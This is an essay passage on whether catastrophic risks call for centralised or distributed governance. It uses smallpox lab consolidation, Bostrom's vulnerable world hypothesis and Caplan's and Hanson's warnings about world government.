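Having more separate actors is dangerous when any one of them could cause a disaster for everyone. This is why smallpox, unlike seeds, should be kept in as few places as possible. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that kept the virus. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up, until only one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union officially held any. If each laboratory independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak each year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 0.2 per cent with two laboratories and 9.5 per cent with a hundred.

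### One world authority or many governments

Bostrom extends this concern to technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few ordinary materials. If ten million people had the skill and only one in a million of them wanted to use it, ten cities might be destroyed.

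Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Protection against every kind of black ball might therefore require both very thorough policing and effective global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone would wear to record them constantly. He accepts that a tyrant could abuse such powers, and he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

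The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could itself become a permanent disaster. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that past totalitarian states softened partly because new leaders were less committed than the old ones, and partly because people could see that freer countries were richer. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare theirs with. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He guessed 0.1 per cent if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25 per cent if only one was left.

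Robin Hanson, another economist, worries about fatal mistakes as well as tyranny. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), he argues that a single government could destroy civilisation with one terrible decision, while many governments are unlikely to all make the same one. He has also argued that regulators in different countries already copy one another closely. If so, the world could lose much of its variety without forming a world government, just as the American seed companies all chose the same type of corn without being told to.

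By Caplan's figures, moving to one world government would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. A yearly risk of 0.03 per cent adds up to about the same chance over a thousand years. So if lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world government would be worth its danger only if it removed a yearly extinction risk of at least about 0.03 per cent. Someone who expects a black ball soon is likely to think it would, while someone who thinks ordinary laws can deal with most inventions is likely to doubt it. Caplan's figures are guesses, however, and a government with limited powers might be much less likely to become a tyranny.

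Countries can also coordinate on a few dangers and stay separate in everything else, as they did with smallpox. This preserves most of the protection that Caplan and Hanson value. Newberry also lists lasting totalitarianism among the threats that separation would probably reduce. Narrow agreements work best when inspectors can find and count the dangerous items, such as laboratories or missiles. They would do much less against weapons that people could make at home, which Bostrom thinks might require constant surveillance.
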